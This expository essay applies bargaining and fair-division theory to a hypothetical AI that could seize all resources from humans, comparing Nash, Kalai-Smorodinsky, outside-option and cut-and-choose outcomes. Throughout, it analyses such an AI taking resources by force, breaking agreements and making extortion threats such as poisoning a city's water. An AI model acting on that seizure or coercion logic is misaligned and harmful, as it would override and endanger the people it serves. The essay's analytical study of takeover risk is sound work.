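# Fair division and threat-based bargaining between humans and a dominant AI

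## What humans and a dominant AI would be dividing

Bargaining theory and fair-division theory are both about how to split something that several parties want. Bargaining theorists start from what each party would get if talks failed, and work out which deal the parties would reach. Fair-division theorists instead start from what each claimant thinks the goods are worth, and look for a split that meets some standard of fairness. If two parties value the goods alike and neither can take anything from the other, both methods give each party half. The results differ when one party could take everything, and some researchers think that AI systems could one day be in that position towards humans. Here, an AI, or a united group of AIs, is *dominant* if it could take all the contested resources whatever humans did.

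A small example, called the standard example from here on, shows how much the results differ. The resources are worth 1 in total, and both sides value them equally. Without a deal, the AI fights for them and is certain to win, but the fight destroys 0.1, leaving the AI with 0.9 and humans with 0. What should the two sides agree to instead?

One answer is to give each side half, because there are two claimants, they want the same thing equally, and having better weapons doesn't strengthen a claim. The other is to give each side what it would have had without a deal (0.9 for the AI and nothing for humans) plus half of the 0.1 that peace saves, so the AI gets 0.95 and humans get 0.05.

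Humans would get ten times as much from the equal split as from the 95 to 5 split, and the gap widens the less a fight would destroy. If it destroyed only 0.01, the same bargaining rule would leave humans with 0.005, while the equal split would still give them 0.5. But in the original case, an AI that accepts half gives up 0.4 that it could have gained by fighting. Defenders of the equal split have to explain why the AI would forgo that 0.4, and defenders of the 95 to 5 split have to explain why the ability to win a fight should count for so much.

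### Utility, threat points and enforcement

"Bargaining" has a broad meaning here. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, applies the term to any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits and diplomacy. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, doesn't even require the parties to communicate, only that each party's actions affect the other.

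In the standard example, each party's share is also its *utility*. A utility is a number for how much a party wants an outcome, and a *payoff* is the utility a party ends up with. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950), which founded the mathematical theory of bargaining, derives these numbers from choices between gambles. Suppose someone finds a sure half of the resources exactly as good as a coin toss for all or nothing. If getting everything has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0, then getting half has utility 0.5. Both parties in the standard example have preferences like this. The zero and the unit of each party's scale are arbitrary, so a utility of 0.5 for humans and 0.5 for the AI does not mean that the two are equally satisfied.

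The *threat point*, or disagreement point, is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, here 0.9 for the AI and 0 for humans. The *surplus* is what agreement adds to the total, here 0.1. In a case this simple, it equals the *cost of conflict*, the share of the resources that a fight would destroy. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) defines a two-person bargaining problem as a set of feasible payoff pairs and a point for the status quo. In this framework, who made the resources, who held them first and who needs them to stay alive matter only if they change those numbers.

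Nash's 1950 paper is limited to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, such as barter between two people who can each go home with their own goods, so strictly it does not cover a dominant AI. Later theorists let the threat point reflect what the parties can do to each other, a step that Mohseni traces to a 1953 paper by Nash. The 0.9 and 0 in the standard example follow that practice.

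A threat point of this kind can lie far below what a party had before the other came along. If humans held all the resources before the AI arrived, a share of 0.05 is better than the threat point but far less than they used to have. Mohseni's central warning is that a deal can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides, and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. The size of the loss depends on how much more productive AI makes resources. In Mohseni's formula for calculations, human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share and s is the productivity of resources in human hands, which was 1 before AI. By that formula, a share of 0.05 would leave humans as well off as when they had everything if AI had made resources twenty times as productive, and worse off if the increase had been smaller.

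*Enforcement* means that somebody outside a deal makes the parties keep it, as a court does with a contract. Nobody could do this to an AI that can overpower everyone. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that even with much weaker AIs, no court could enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. The remaining option is a *self-enforcing agreement*, which each party prefers to keep even though no outsider would punish a breach. The economist Telser (1980) gave the usual test in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, which is that a party breaks off if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by going on.

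### Seizure and extortion

In the standard example, the AI uses force only for *seizure*, which means taking resources because it gains from having them. For example, an AI might occupy a country's power stations to run its own computers. An *extortion threat* is a threat to do harm that the threatener would not do for its own sake. An AI that wanted the same power stations might threaten to poison a city's water unless the government hands them over, even though poisoned water is of no use to it.

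In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling drew the same distinction between taking what you want and making someone give it to you. He wrote that brute force succeeds when it is used, while the power to hurt succeeds best when it is held in reserve. A bulldozer can push through a junction whatever the other drivers want, but an ordinary driver who wants to go first has to threaten a collision that would probably damage both cars.

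Ten years earlier, Schelling had pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the driver's threat is odd because the person who makes it has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after. The driver therefore has to persuade others that the collision would happen, perhaps by speeding up until it is too late to stop. An AI that warns of seizure doesn't need to do anything like this, because in the standard example it gets 0.9 by fighting and 0.5 from an equal split, and humans who know those numbers have good reason to believe the warning.

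The distinction also changes how much each side gets. Suppose the AI could also threaten humans with suffering that they consider worse than having nothing, say at −0.1, and that carrying out the threat would neither harm nor benefit the AI. If humans believed the threat, the rule that produced the 95 to 5 split would instead give the AI everything, a further gain of 0.05, and leave humans with 0.

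Schelling noted that some actions both seize something and frighten people into giving up more. He also noted that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. A dominant AI could seize mines, land and computers, but it would have to pay or threaten people to get their future labour.

### Whether a division is just, rational or lasting

We can ask whether a proposed division would be just, whether rational parties would agree to it, and whether it would last. People often treat these as the same question, and Nash's paper is an early example. In the same passage, he describes his solution as the point on which two rational people would settle and as what they might accept as "fair bargains". This is a limited notion of fairness. His symmetry condition says that two people in mirror-image positions get equal payoffs, which he explains as equal bargaining skill, and he does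 not mention what either person deserves or needs.

The political scientist Fearon, in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, treated agreeing on terms and enforcing them as separate problems, and a government can solve either one without solving the other. States can always write an arms or trade treaty in many ways, so they first have to bargain over which version to adopt and then get each other to comply.

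In the standard example, an equal split is a natural candidate for a just division. But an AI that cares only about its own payoff would have no reason to agree to it, and if it did agree, it would gain 0.4 by breaking the agreement. The 95 to 5 split makes both sides better off than a fight would, so both have a reason to accept it. Whether it lasts depends on how much a fight would destroy. If the AI's weapons improved until a fight destroyed only 0.03, the AI would get 0.97 by fighting, and the agreement would collapse even though nobody had made a mistake in reaching it. A division that gave the AI everything would be very durable, because nothing would be left to take, but humans would gain nothing by agreeing to it and few people would call it just.

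### What the example takes for granted

The standard example treats each side as a single party. Salib and Goldstein do the same, following models of war that treat whole states as single players. They suggest this may be accurate for AIs, since millions of copies with identical goals would act as one decision-maker if they could coordinate. Humans are less united. In one of Mohseni's results, identical human groups that compete to supply something the AI needs undercut one another until each gets only its threat-point payoff. A coalition that jointly controlled the supply could do much better, but the rest of humanity would then depend on how that coalition treated them, so a deal that seems good for humans might benefit only a few of them.

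The resources in the example are divisible and already exist, which is roughly true of land, energy and computing power. An off-switch and an AI's right to improve itself fit the example badly because, as Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, any concession on them also changes who would win a later fight. Future production fits badly too, because an AI cannot steal what does not yet exist (Thompson, 2025, *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*). The example also leaves out ordinary trade, since both sides value everything alike. In Nash's illustration, Jack owns a pen worth 1 to him and 10 to his partner Bill. If humans and an AI had many goods they valued this differently, the surplus from trading them could be much larger than the losses from a fight.

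The AI also has goals and can keep or break an agreement. Mohseni points out that if an AI only carries out its owners' wishes, the second party is the owners. An AI does not have to be conscious to have goals in this sense, because Mohseni infers its preferences from what it reliably does. The AI in the standard example also doesn't care about human welfare, and Thompson makes the same assumption. An AI that fully shared human preferences would have no dispute with humans to settle.

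### Earlier models of humans and AI as bargainers

Only a few writers have described relations between humans and AI in these terms, and most of them had a weaker AI in mind. In Goldstein's model, two sides bargain or fight over a pot worth 1, war destroys a fraction d of it, and one side wins with probability p. The standard example is that model with p set to 1 and d to 0.1. Goldstein would object to setting p to 1, because he confines his analysis to AI of roughly human power. He argues that strategic models don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side's losses from conflict shrink toward nothing as the gap in power grows. Salib and Goldstein likewise study "moderate-power" systems and set aside any that could reliably overpower humanity, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models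 and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that can cooperate or fight and human authorities that can trust it or strike first, and a clash in that model also does heavy damage to both sides.

This restriction is needed because the standard example has no surplus to divide if conflict wastes nothing. Schelling made the same observation about states, noting that a country with enough military force may not need to bargain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states more bluntly that negotiation relies on a balance of power. It compares advanced AI to an invasive species, which can displace the natives, whereas a predator at least needs its prey to survive. But an AI that was sure to win could still lose a tenth of the prize in the conflict, and avoiding that loss would give both sides something to gain from a deal.

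Thompson and Mohseni both consider a very strong AI. Thompson starts with an AI that must choose whether to buy or steal zinc that humans own, then removes human defences one at a time. In Thompson's analysis, the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor flee to a rival AI, and the AI is too short-sighted to value what they would produce later. Mohseni is less hopeful, concluding that an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them will leave them as well off as before only if the damage they could do in a fight is larger than the share they need. If a fight would destroy 0.1, any deal the AI prefers to fighting leaves humans with less than 0.1. Mohseni judges such deals against life before AI, and notes that judging them by a standard of fair division would change some of the verdicts.

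## What the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give the stronger party

The 95 to 5 split in the standard example comes from a *bargaining solution*, a rule that uses the feasible payoffs and the threat point to pick one division. The two best-known rules are the Nash solution from 1950 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from 1975. They rest on different ideas of a reasonable outcome, but both give the dominant AI 0.95 and humans 0.05 because they divide only the gains over the threat point, which total just 0.1 in the standard example.

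### Nash's axioms and formula

In his 1950 paper, Nash set out axioms that a bargaining outcome should satisfy, rather than modeling the haggling, and proved that only one rule satisfies them all. *Efficiency* rules out a deal if another feasible deal would be better for both sides. *Symmetry* requires equal payoffs when the set of feasible payoffs looks the same from both sides. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that if the parties would choose a deal from a set of options, they would also choose it from any subset that contains it. Nash defended this axiom by imagining two people who agree on which deal is fair and then promise to ignore some of the others, which should not change their choice. Finally, the outcome must not depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of either party's utility scale, so Nash put each party's zero at the threat point.

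The rule that follows is to choose the feasible deal with the largest value of

(AI's payoff − AI's threat payoff) × (humans' payoff − humans' threat payoff),

leaving out any deal that puts either side below its threat payoff.

We can prove this by choosing units in which the deal with the largest product of gains is worth 1 to each side. No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could hold a lottery with a high chance of the (1, 1) deal and a small chance of the other one, and the product of their expected gains would be above 1, which is supposed to be the largest feasible product. Every feasible pair therefore lies in a larger, symmetric set whose best points all have gains adding up to 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the solution for the larger set is (1, 1), and by independence it is also the solution for the original set.

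In the standard example, if humans get a share x, they gain x and the AI gains 1 − x − 0.9, or 0.1 − x. The product of these gains, x(0.1 − x), is zero when x is 0 or 0.1 and largest halfway between, at x = 0.05.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky alternative

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaced independence with an axiom called *individual monotonicity*. Suppose new deals become possible, so that for every payoff the AI might get, the best payoff humans could get alongside it is at least as high as before, while the AI's own best payoff stays the same. Individual monotonicity requires that humans do not end up with less.

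Nash's rule can violate this. In one example, both sides have a threat point of zero, each could gain at most 1, and the best balanced deal gives each 0.75. Nash's rule picks that deal. A new technology then makes possible a deal that gives the AI 1 and humans 0.7. Humans have lost no options, but the product of gains is 0.7 under the new deal and about 0.56 under the old one, so Nash's rule switches to the new deal and humans drop from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would instead give each side about 0.77.

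The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of their best feasible gains and makes that fraction as large as possible. A side's best feasible gain is the most it could gain from a deal that the other side would still accept. In the standard example, humans would accept anything down to 0, so the AI's best payoff is 1 and its best gain is 0.1. The AI would accept nothing below 0.9, so humans' best gain is also 0.1. The largest fraction both sides can receive is half, so each gains 0.05. The AI's power both raises the point from which its own gains start and limits the most that humans can get.

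The two rules agree here because, after we drop every deal that one side would refuse and measure gains from the threat point, all that remains is a prize of 0.1 that the parties can divide in any proportion. This problem is symmetric, so any efficient and symmetric rule splits the 0.1 in half. What humans get in this case therefore depends on the decision to measure gains from what the AI could seize, not on the remaining axiom, about which Nash and his successors disagree.

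Disagreement point monotonicity means that a party whose threat payoff rises, while everything else stays the same, must not end up worse off. It would be hard to remove this property from either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule while keeping the rest. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (Rachmilevitch, 2010) derives the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule from axioms that include it. Together with a restricted form of Nash's independence axiom, disagreement point monotonicity can replace individual monotonicity in the derivation.

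### Uncertain victory and different costs of conflict

The same calculation works for an AI that might lose. Let p be the AI's chance of winning and c the share of the resources that a fight would destroy. The winner takes whatever survives, so the threat payoffs are p(1 − c) for the AI and (1 − p)(1 − c) for humans. Together they come to 1 − c, which leaves a surplus of c for the two sides to share equally. Under either solution, then, humans get

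(1 − p)(1 − c) + c/2.

| AI's chance of winning | Human share if a fight destroys 1% | If it destroys 10% | If it destroys 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10.4% | 14% | 30% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 5.9% | 25.5% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |

Equivalently, the human share is 1/2 − (p − 1/2)(1 − c). Humans fall short of an equal share by the AI's military edge, p − 1/2, multiplied by the fraction of the resources that would survive a fight, 1 − c. When the two sides are equally strong, the shortfall is zero no matter how destructive a fight would be, and bargaining gives the same result as fair division. As p approaches 1 and c approaches 0, the human share approaches zero.

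Humans who cannot win a fight receive only the second term, c/2. If they could make a fight destroy 20% of the resources instead of 10%, their share would double from 0.05 to 0.1. If they instead gained a 5% chance of victory, with the damage still at 10%, their share would rise to 0.095. Mohseni therefore recommends preserving humans' ability to inflict losses on AI, but expects this leverage to fade because the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of what a more capable AI can produce.

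Humans may also get less than an equal split of the surplus, since they are unlikely to bargain as skilfully as an AI that outclasses them. Mohseni uses a version of Nash's rule that weights each side's gain by its bargaining power, a catch-all for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make commitments. If the AI's weight is w and humans' weight is 1 − w, humans get (1 − w) × 0.1 in the standard example. A weight of 0.9 for the AI would cut their share to 0.01, and as the weight approaches 1, their share falls toward their threat payoff.

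### When one side values resources unevenly

So far, we have assumed that each extra unit of resources is worth the same to its owner. But for most people, the first loaf of bread matters more than the hundredth. Suppose instead that human utility is the square root of the human share, while the AI's utility function is unchanged. Humans would then value a sure quarter of the resources as much as a coin toss for all or nothing.

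Nash's rule now maximizes √x × (0.1 − x), which gives humans 3.3% of the resources instead of 5%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of its best feasible gain, which is √0.1 for humans and 0.1 for the AI, so humans get 3.8%. Both rules give humans less because humans value the first few units so highly. The usual explanation is that a party with this kind of utility is averse to risk and concedes more to avoid a breakdown. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, also found that the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share, in a model where each player chooses how tough to be and toughness raises the risk that talks collapse.

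If neither side could take anything by force, the threat point would be zero for both, and the same square-root utility would give humans 33% under Nash's rule and 38% under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Risk aversion therefore reduces the human share below half, and the choice of rule changes it by up to 5 points. The actual threat point reduces the share under either rule to a tenth of that, because the parties split 0.1 instead of 1 in the same proportions.

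If the AI instead had diminishing returns, with square-root utility, and humans kept their original linear utility, Nash's rule would give humans 67% with a threat point of zero but only 5.03% in the standard example. Bargaining in the standard example covers only AI shares between 0.9 and 1, where a square-root curve is almost a straight line. An AI that gets little from its last tenth of the resources would therefore give humans almost nothing extra in this kind of negotiation, unless its wants were so limited that it didn't care about that tenth at all.

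Risk aversion weakens humans' bargaining position more when the outcome of a war is uncertain. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, modelled two parties who can fight over land or divide it, and showed that with diminishing returns each would rather have a sure share equal to its chance of winning than a winner-take-all contest. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning and a fight destroys 10% of the resources, Nash's rule gives humans with linear utility 14%. If humans instead have square-root utility, a one-in-ten chance of keeping what survives is worth as much to them as a sure 0.9% of the resources, and the rule gives them about 8%.

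### Choosing what to threaten

In all these calculations the threat point is given. In Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), the parties choose it themselves. Each side first commits to what it will do if there is no deal, and then both sides make demands simultaneously. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for; otherwise both threats are carried out.

In the second stage alone, any efficient division can be stable. For example, if humans expect the AI to demand 0.97, their best reply is to ask for 0.03. Nash addressed this by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure which pairs of demands are compatible. Raising a demand then brings a small gain if the deal goes through and a slightly higher risk of losing everything above the threat point. The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) goes through the argument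 and shows that as the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach the deal with the largest product of gains.

The first stage is easiest to follow when one side's gain is the other's equal loss, as it is with linear utilities. Nash's solution then gives the AI

1/2 + (AI's threat payoff − humans' threat payoff)/2.

Only the difference between the threat payoffs matters, so a party benefits from a threat that would hurt the other side more than it would hurt the party itself. The choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game with a definite value, and every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

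Suppose the AI could fight in an especially cruel way that lowers its own payoff by a further 0.02 and leaves humans at −0.06, which they consider worse than having nothing. The gap between the threat payoffs widens from 0.9 to 0.94, so the AI's share rises from 0.95 to 0.97 and the human share falls from 0.05 to 0.03. This is an extortion threat, because the AI would lose by carrying it out. But humans can choose threats too. If they could instead commit to destroying another 0.2 of the resources during a takeover, the AI's threat payoff would fall from 0.9 to 0.7 and the human share would triple from 0.05 to 0.15.

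These results hold only if the threats are binding. Binmore and his co-authors stress this condition and share Schelling's doubts about how often anyone can commit to a threat in advance. The condition matters less for ordinary seizure, and for humans about to lose everything, who would have little to lose by wrecking what they could. Some theorists have designed bargaining rules that weaken threats of cruelty that would also hurt the party carrying them out.

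### Seizure as an outside option

Nash's rule treats seizure as the result of failing to agree. But a dominant AI can accept the current offer, keep talking, or walk out and attack. An *outside option* is what a party can get by leaving the talks for good, as distinct from what it gets while they continue. This distinction is worth 0.05 to humans in the standard example.

In the usual model of drawn-out bargaining, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize of 1, and each round of delay multiplies its value by a fraction δ. A player who refuses an offer makes the next one, so the current proposer has to offer δm, where m is the amount a proposer can expect to get. The proposer keeps the rest, so m = 1 − δm, which gives m = 1/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.53 and the other player 0.47. When offers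 follow one another quickly, δ is close to 1 and the split is nearly equal.

Now suppose the AI can refuse an offer and then leave and fight, for a payoff of 0.9. It would otherwise expect about half, so this threat is credible and humans have to offer 0.9, but they don't have to offer more. Suppose they offer exactly 0.9 and δ is 0.99. If the AI held out for one more round and made its own proposal, humans would turn down anything below 0.099, because they could wait another round and get 0.1. The AI could therefore get 0.901, which is worth only 0.892 today, so it is better off accepting 0.9. It could also threaten to attack unless it got 0.95, but it would gain nothing by carrying out that threat, because attacking also yields 0.9.

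The AI therefore gets 0.9 and humans get 0.1, which is the whole cost of conflict instead of half of it. Economists call this the *outside-option principle*. According to the survey, an outside option has no effect unless it is better than what the party would get by bargaining without it, in which case the party gets the value of the option and no more. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) calls the common practice of using outside options as the threat point in Nash's formula naive, and reports laboratory results that favour the newer prediction.

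Under the outside-option principle, humans get 1 − p(1 − c) of the resources when the AI's option of fighting is worth more than half, and half when neither side's option is. Here p is the AI's chance of victory and c is the share of the resources a fight would destroy. If the AI is certain to win but a fight would destroy 60% of the resources, Nash's formula with seizure as the threat point gives humans 30%. Under the outside-option principle they get 50%, because the AI would get only 40% by fighting and so accepts an equal split out of self-interest alone.

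If much of what the AI wants does not exist yet, humans can get a larger share even when a fight would be less destructive. Thompson points out that people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, which would deprive a thief of their future output. Suppose half the value in the standard example consists of goods that people have yet to make and would never make after a takeover. The AI could then seize only 0.45. Humans would get 27.5% under Nash's rule if that amount is treated as a threat point, and half if it is treated as an outside option. Both shares depend on the AI needing human work, and they fall back towards the original figures as machines take over that work.

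### Which reading of seizure fits

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) modelled two reasons for parties to settle. In the first model, the parties are impatient. In the second, they don't mind delay, but after each refusal the talks might break down for reasons outside their control. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, both models lead to the Nash solution, but with different threat points. In the first model, the threat point is what the parties get while they go on disagreeing, and in the second it is what they get after a breakdown.

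Seizure therefore belongs in the threat point if a fight could start without anyone deciding to start it, for example through a false alarm in a military network or a third party's attack that both sides misread. It also belongs there if the AI is already taking resources gradually during the talks, since any delay then includes some seizure, or if both sides can make final demands they cannot withdraw, as in Nash's 1953 game. Seizure is an outside option if the AI has to decide to end the talks and humans can always make one more offer before it does.

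Real talks may involve both impatience and the risk of accidents, and the survey gives a formula for this case. Let a be the rate at which accidents would end the talks and r the rate at which the parties discount the future, and suppose that neither side gets anything while they talk. The AI's threat payoff is then 0.9 × a/(a + r). If a and r are equal, that is 0.45, and Nash's rule would give the AI 0.725. But the AI could get 0.9 by attacking, so humans have to offer 0.9 and keep 0.1. Their share falls below 0.1 only when a is more than eight times r, and it approaches 0.05 as r becomes negligible compared with a. By this formula, 0.1 is the better estimate of the humans' share unless the risk of accidental war matters far more than impatience.

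That estimate depends heavily on the order of moves. The survey describes a variant in which a player can leave right after the other side rejects its proposal, so it can present the proposal as final. In some equilibria of that game the players treat the ultimatum as real, and in others they treat it as a bluff. If a dominant AI could make one truly final offer, humans would have to accept almost nothing. If humans could make the final offer, they would keep 0.1 of the resources. The Nash solution gives them 0.05, halfway between these extremes. The choice of model therefore affects only how one tenth of the resources is divided, and the AI gets the other nine tenths in every case.

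Some results cast doubt on any precise figure. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* examines parties who can help or harm each other while they negotiate, and finds that many outcomes are usually possible, including wasteful ones, even when both sides know everything about each other. Humans and an AI would be in this position, because they would keep trading, spying and building weapons during the talks. The survey also notes as a concern that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options, though in a model that isn't strictly comparable.

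Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, let either side in Rubinstein's bargaining game try to impose a settlement by force. Force succeeds with a known probability, but only the side using it knows how much it would lose by fighting. Powell calls a side dissatisfied if it would rather fight than accept what it would get if force were impossible. Since fighting brings losses, at most one side can be dissatisfied. The satisfied side in effect makes its best take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the dissatisfied side either accepts it or fights. Both sides keep what they already hold while they bargain. Even humans who held everything would therefore have to hand over about 0.9 of it if the AI were sure to win and would lose only 0.1 by fighting.

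The private costs make war possible. Suppose humans know only that fighting would cost the AI somewhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. An offer of 0.9 would satisfy the AI half the time. A higher offer would be safer but would leave humans with less, and 0.9 maximizes their average payoff. They get 0.1 half the time and lose a war the other half, for an average of 0.05. Powell found that if both sides are risk-neutral, a breakdown never becomes less likely, and may become more likely, as the gap widens between the result expected from force and the result of bargaining without it. With a dominant AI, that gap is about as large as it can be, so uncertainty about the AI's costs could cancel the whole advantage that humans get from the outside-option principle.

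### A prediction or an arbitrator's award

In 1950 Nash described his solution as the satisfaction each person should expect from the situation, or what the opportunity to bargain should be worth to them. Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, made the second idea precise by showing that Nash's formula measures how much a player would value taking part in the bargaining if that player were neutral towards strategic risk, which is uncertainty about how the other player will act. On this reading, 0.05 is roughly what taking part should be worth to humans, whether or not that outcome is just.

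Kalai and Smorodinsky present their axioms as a description of how players behave, so their rule is also a kind of prediction. The 1989 survey is the most explicit about this approach, treating questions about what a just agreement would be, or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute, as peripheral to the theory. It follows the Nash program, in which axioms are justified by matching the result of an explicit model of negotiation. Nash had used both methods in the 1950 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, published by the RAND Corporation, where he derived his solution first from axioms and then from a model of the negotiation process.

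As a prediction about humans and a dominant AI, the figure of 0.05 rests on strong assumptions. Nash assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Humans would probably know much less about the AI's costs and aims than it would know about theirs. Both the weighted version of Nash's rule and Powell's model suggest that such a gap would hurt humans. The prediction that humans get at most the cost of conflict is more reliable, because it requires only that a self-interested AI refuse any deal worse than fighting.

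Others do use the Nash solution as a standard for what someone ought to propose. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) makes it the target for AI systems that suggest compromises, and warns that systems trained on records of human negotiations learn to copy wasteful deals, biases and imbalances of power. Aiming for the Nash solution would correct the waste but not an imbalance that is already in the threat point, so an AI mediator that followed the rule perfectly would still recommend 95 to 5 in the standard example.

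An arbitrator could instead set the threat point at zero for both sides, reasoning that the power to seize something creates no right to it. The axioms neither support nor rule out this moral judgement. Nash's rule would then produce an equal split, but the AI would do better by ignoring the award. An arbitrator who needed the AI's consent could decide only how to divide the remaining 0.1, so humans would get at most a tenth of the resources.

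## What fair-division criteria require, and what they assume

An arbitrator who sets the threat point at zero for both sides has moved from bargaining theory to fair division. Fair-division theory goes back to a 1948 paper by the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus about sharing a cake among people who like different parts of it, and economists took up the subject in the late 1960s. Mathematicians and economists both set criteria for a fair division that don't depend on anyone's ability to seize the cake, then look for divisions or procedures that meet them.

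In the standard example, all the usual criteria lead to an equal split, so we need a second example to distinguish them. Suppose the resources are Earth and space. Humans value Earth at 0.8 and space at 0.2, while the AI values Earth at 0.3 and space at 0.7, so the whole is worth 1 to each. Values are *additive*, meaning a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, and half of Earth is worth half as much as all of it.

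### Four criteria

*Proportionality* requires that each of n claimants gets at least 1/n of the whole by its own valuation. *Fair Division via the Cake-Cutting Share* (2024) credits the idea to Steinhaus. With two claimants, each must value its share at no less than half of the whole. Splitting each resource equally would meet this requirement, and so would giving Earth to humans and space to the AI.

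*Envy-freeness* requires that no claimant prefers another's share to its own. *Fair Division via the Cake-Cutting Share* attributes the first formal statement to Gamow and Stern in 1958. Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) credits Duncan Foley in 1967, but adds that Jan Tinbergen had described the same test in 1953. Thomson also warns that the name is misleading, because the test compares shares and has nothing to do with resentment. We can therefore apply it to an AI that has preferences but no feelings.

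*Between proportionnality and envy-freeness* (2025) notes that with additive values, an envy-free division is always proportional. If a claimant values none of the n shares above its own, its own must be worth at least the average, 1/n of the total. A proportional division among three claimants may not be envy-free, since a claimant who values its own share at a third of the total may value another's at two thirds. With only two claimants, the criteria are equivalent, because a claimant who values its own share at half or more must value the other's at half or less.

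As in Nash's axioms, *efficiency* rules out a division if another one would help one party without hurting anyone else. Giving each side half of each resource is proportional and envy-free but inefficient, because each side gets 0.5, while the Earth-and-space split would give humans 0.8 and the AI 0.7. But handing everything to the AI is efficient, and so is every split in the standard example that uses up the resources, including 95 to 5. Bargaining theorists and fair-division theorists can therefore share this criterion and still disagree about the others.

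*Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes* is a way to divide goods both fairly and efficiently. Each claimant receives the same amount of play money, and we look for prices at which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and nothing is left over. *(Almost Full) EFX Exists for Four Agents (and Beyond)* (2021) attributes the idea to a 1974 paper by the economist Hal Varian. In the example, if each side has 1 unit of money and Earth and space cost 1 each, humans can buy either Earth, which they value at 0.8, or space, which they value at 0.2, so they buy Earth. The AI buys space for the same reason.

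When everyone has the same money to buy shares, the result is always envy-free, because anyone who preferred another's share could have bought it. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) proves this formally.

### Cut-and-choose

The best-known procedure for two claimants is cut-and-choose, in which one party divides the resources into two pieces and the other picks one. If the cutter makes the pieces equal by its own valuation, it gets half whichever piece the chooser takes. The chooser can always get at least half by its own valuation, because two pieces worth 1 together cannot both be worth less than 0.5. The outcome is therefore proportional and envy-free, and neither side needs to know what the other wants.

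If humans cut and want to guarantee themselves half, they could put five eighths of Earth in one piece and everything else in the other, which makes each piece worth 0.5 to them. The AI values the first piece at about 0.19 and the second at 0.81, so it takes the second and humans get 0.5. If the AI cuts instead, it could put five sevenths of space in one piece and Earth and the rest of space in the other. Humans would take the second piece, worth 0.86 to them, and leave the AI with 0.5. Choosing is better than cutting here, but only because the cutter doesn't know the other side's preferences. Humans who knew the AI's preferences could make the second cut themselves, add slightly more to the AI's piece so that it would choose that one, and keep almost 0.86.

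These guarantees hold whatever the other party does within the procedure, which only allows one party to cut and the other to pick a piece. Two children sharing a cake usually have a parent nearby who would object if one of them took both pieces, but a dominant AI has no such supervisor. If humans divided the standard resources into equal halves, the AI could pick one and then seize the other, ending up with 0.9 after the fight. Letting the AI cut and humans choose would not help, because the AI could seize the piece humans had chosen.

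The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea contains a real version of divide-and-choose. An applicant from a developed country that wants to mine the deep seabed must propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value. An international authority then reserves one of the two sites for developing countries. Divide-and-choose alone gives the divider no reason to respect the choice, but here the applicant has one because it needs a contract from the authority to mine the other site.

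Fair-division theorists rarely discuss this assumption, but Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues come close in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016). They motivate the fair share guarantee, a test requiring that nobody end up worse off than with an equal portion of every resource, by treating equal division as a default that each participant "can (virtually) enforce". A dominant AI can enforce 0.9 for itself, while the humans facing it can enforce nothing. If the default must be something the parties could actually bring about, this argument supports starting from what the AI could seize rather than from equal division.

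### Who owns the resources

Fair-division criteria also assume that the claimants own the resources in common. Thomson's survey distinguishes this case from one in which each person starts with their own possessions, and *Equity with Dedicated Factors* (2019) interprets the raw materials in its model as common property.

The outcome depends heavily on who owns what at the start. If humans owned both Earth and space, the AI would have nothing to trade and would end up with nothing. If humans owned Earth and the AI owned space, each side would already hold what it wanted most, and they would not trade. Equal incomes follow only if we first decide that each side owns half of everything. The equal split in the standard example is therefore a concession of 0.5 by humans if the baseline is a world in which they held all the resources, and a concession of 0.4 by the AI if the baseline is what it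 could take.

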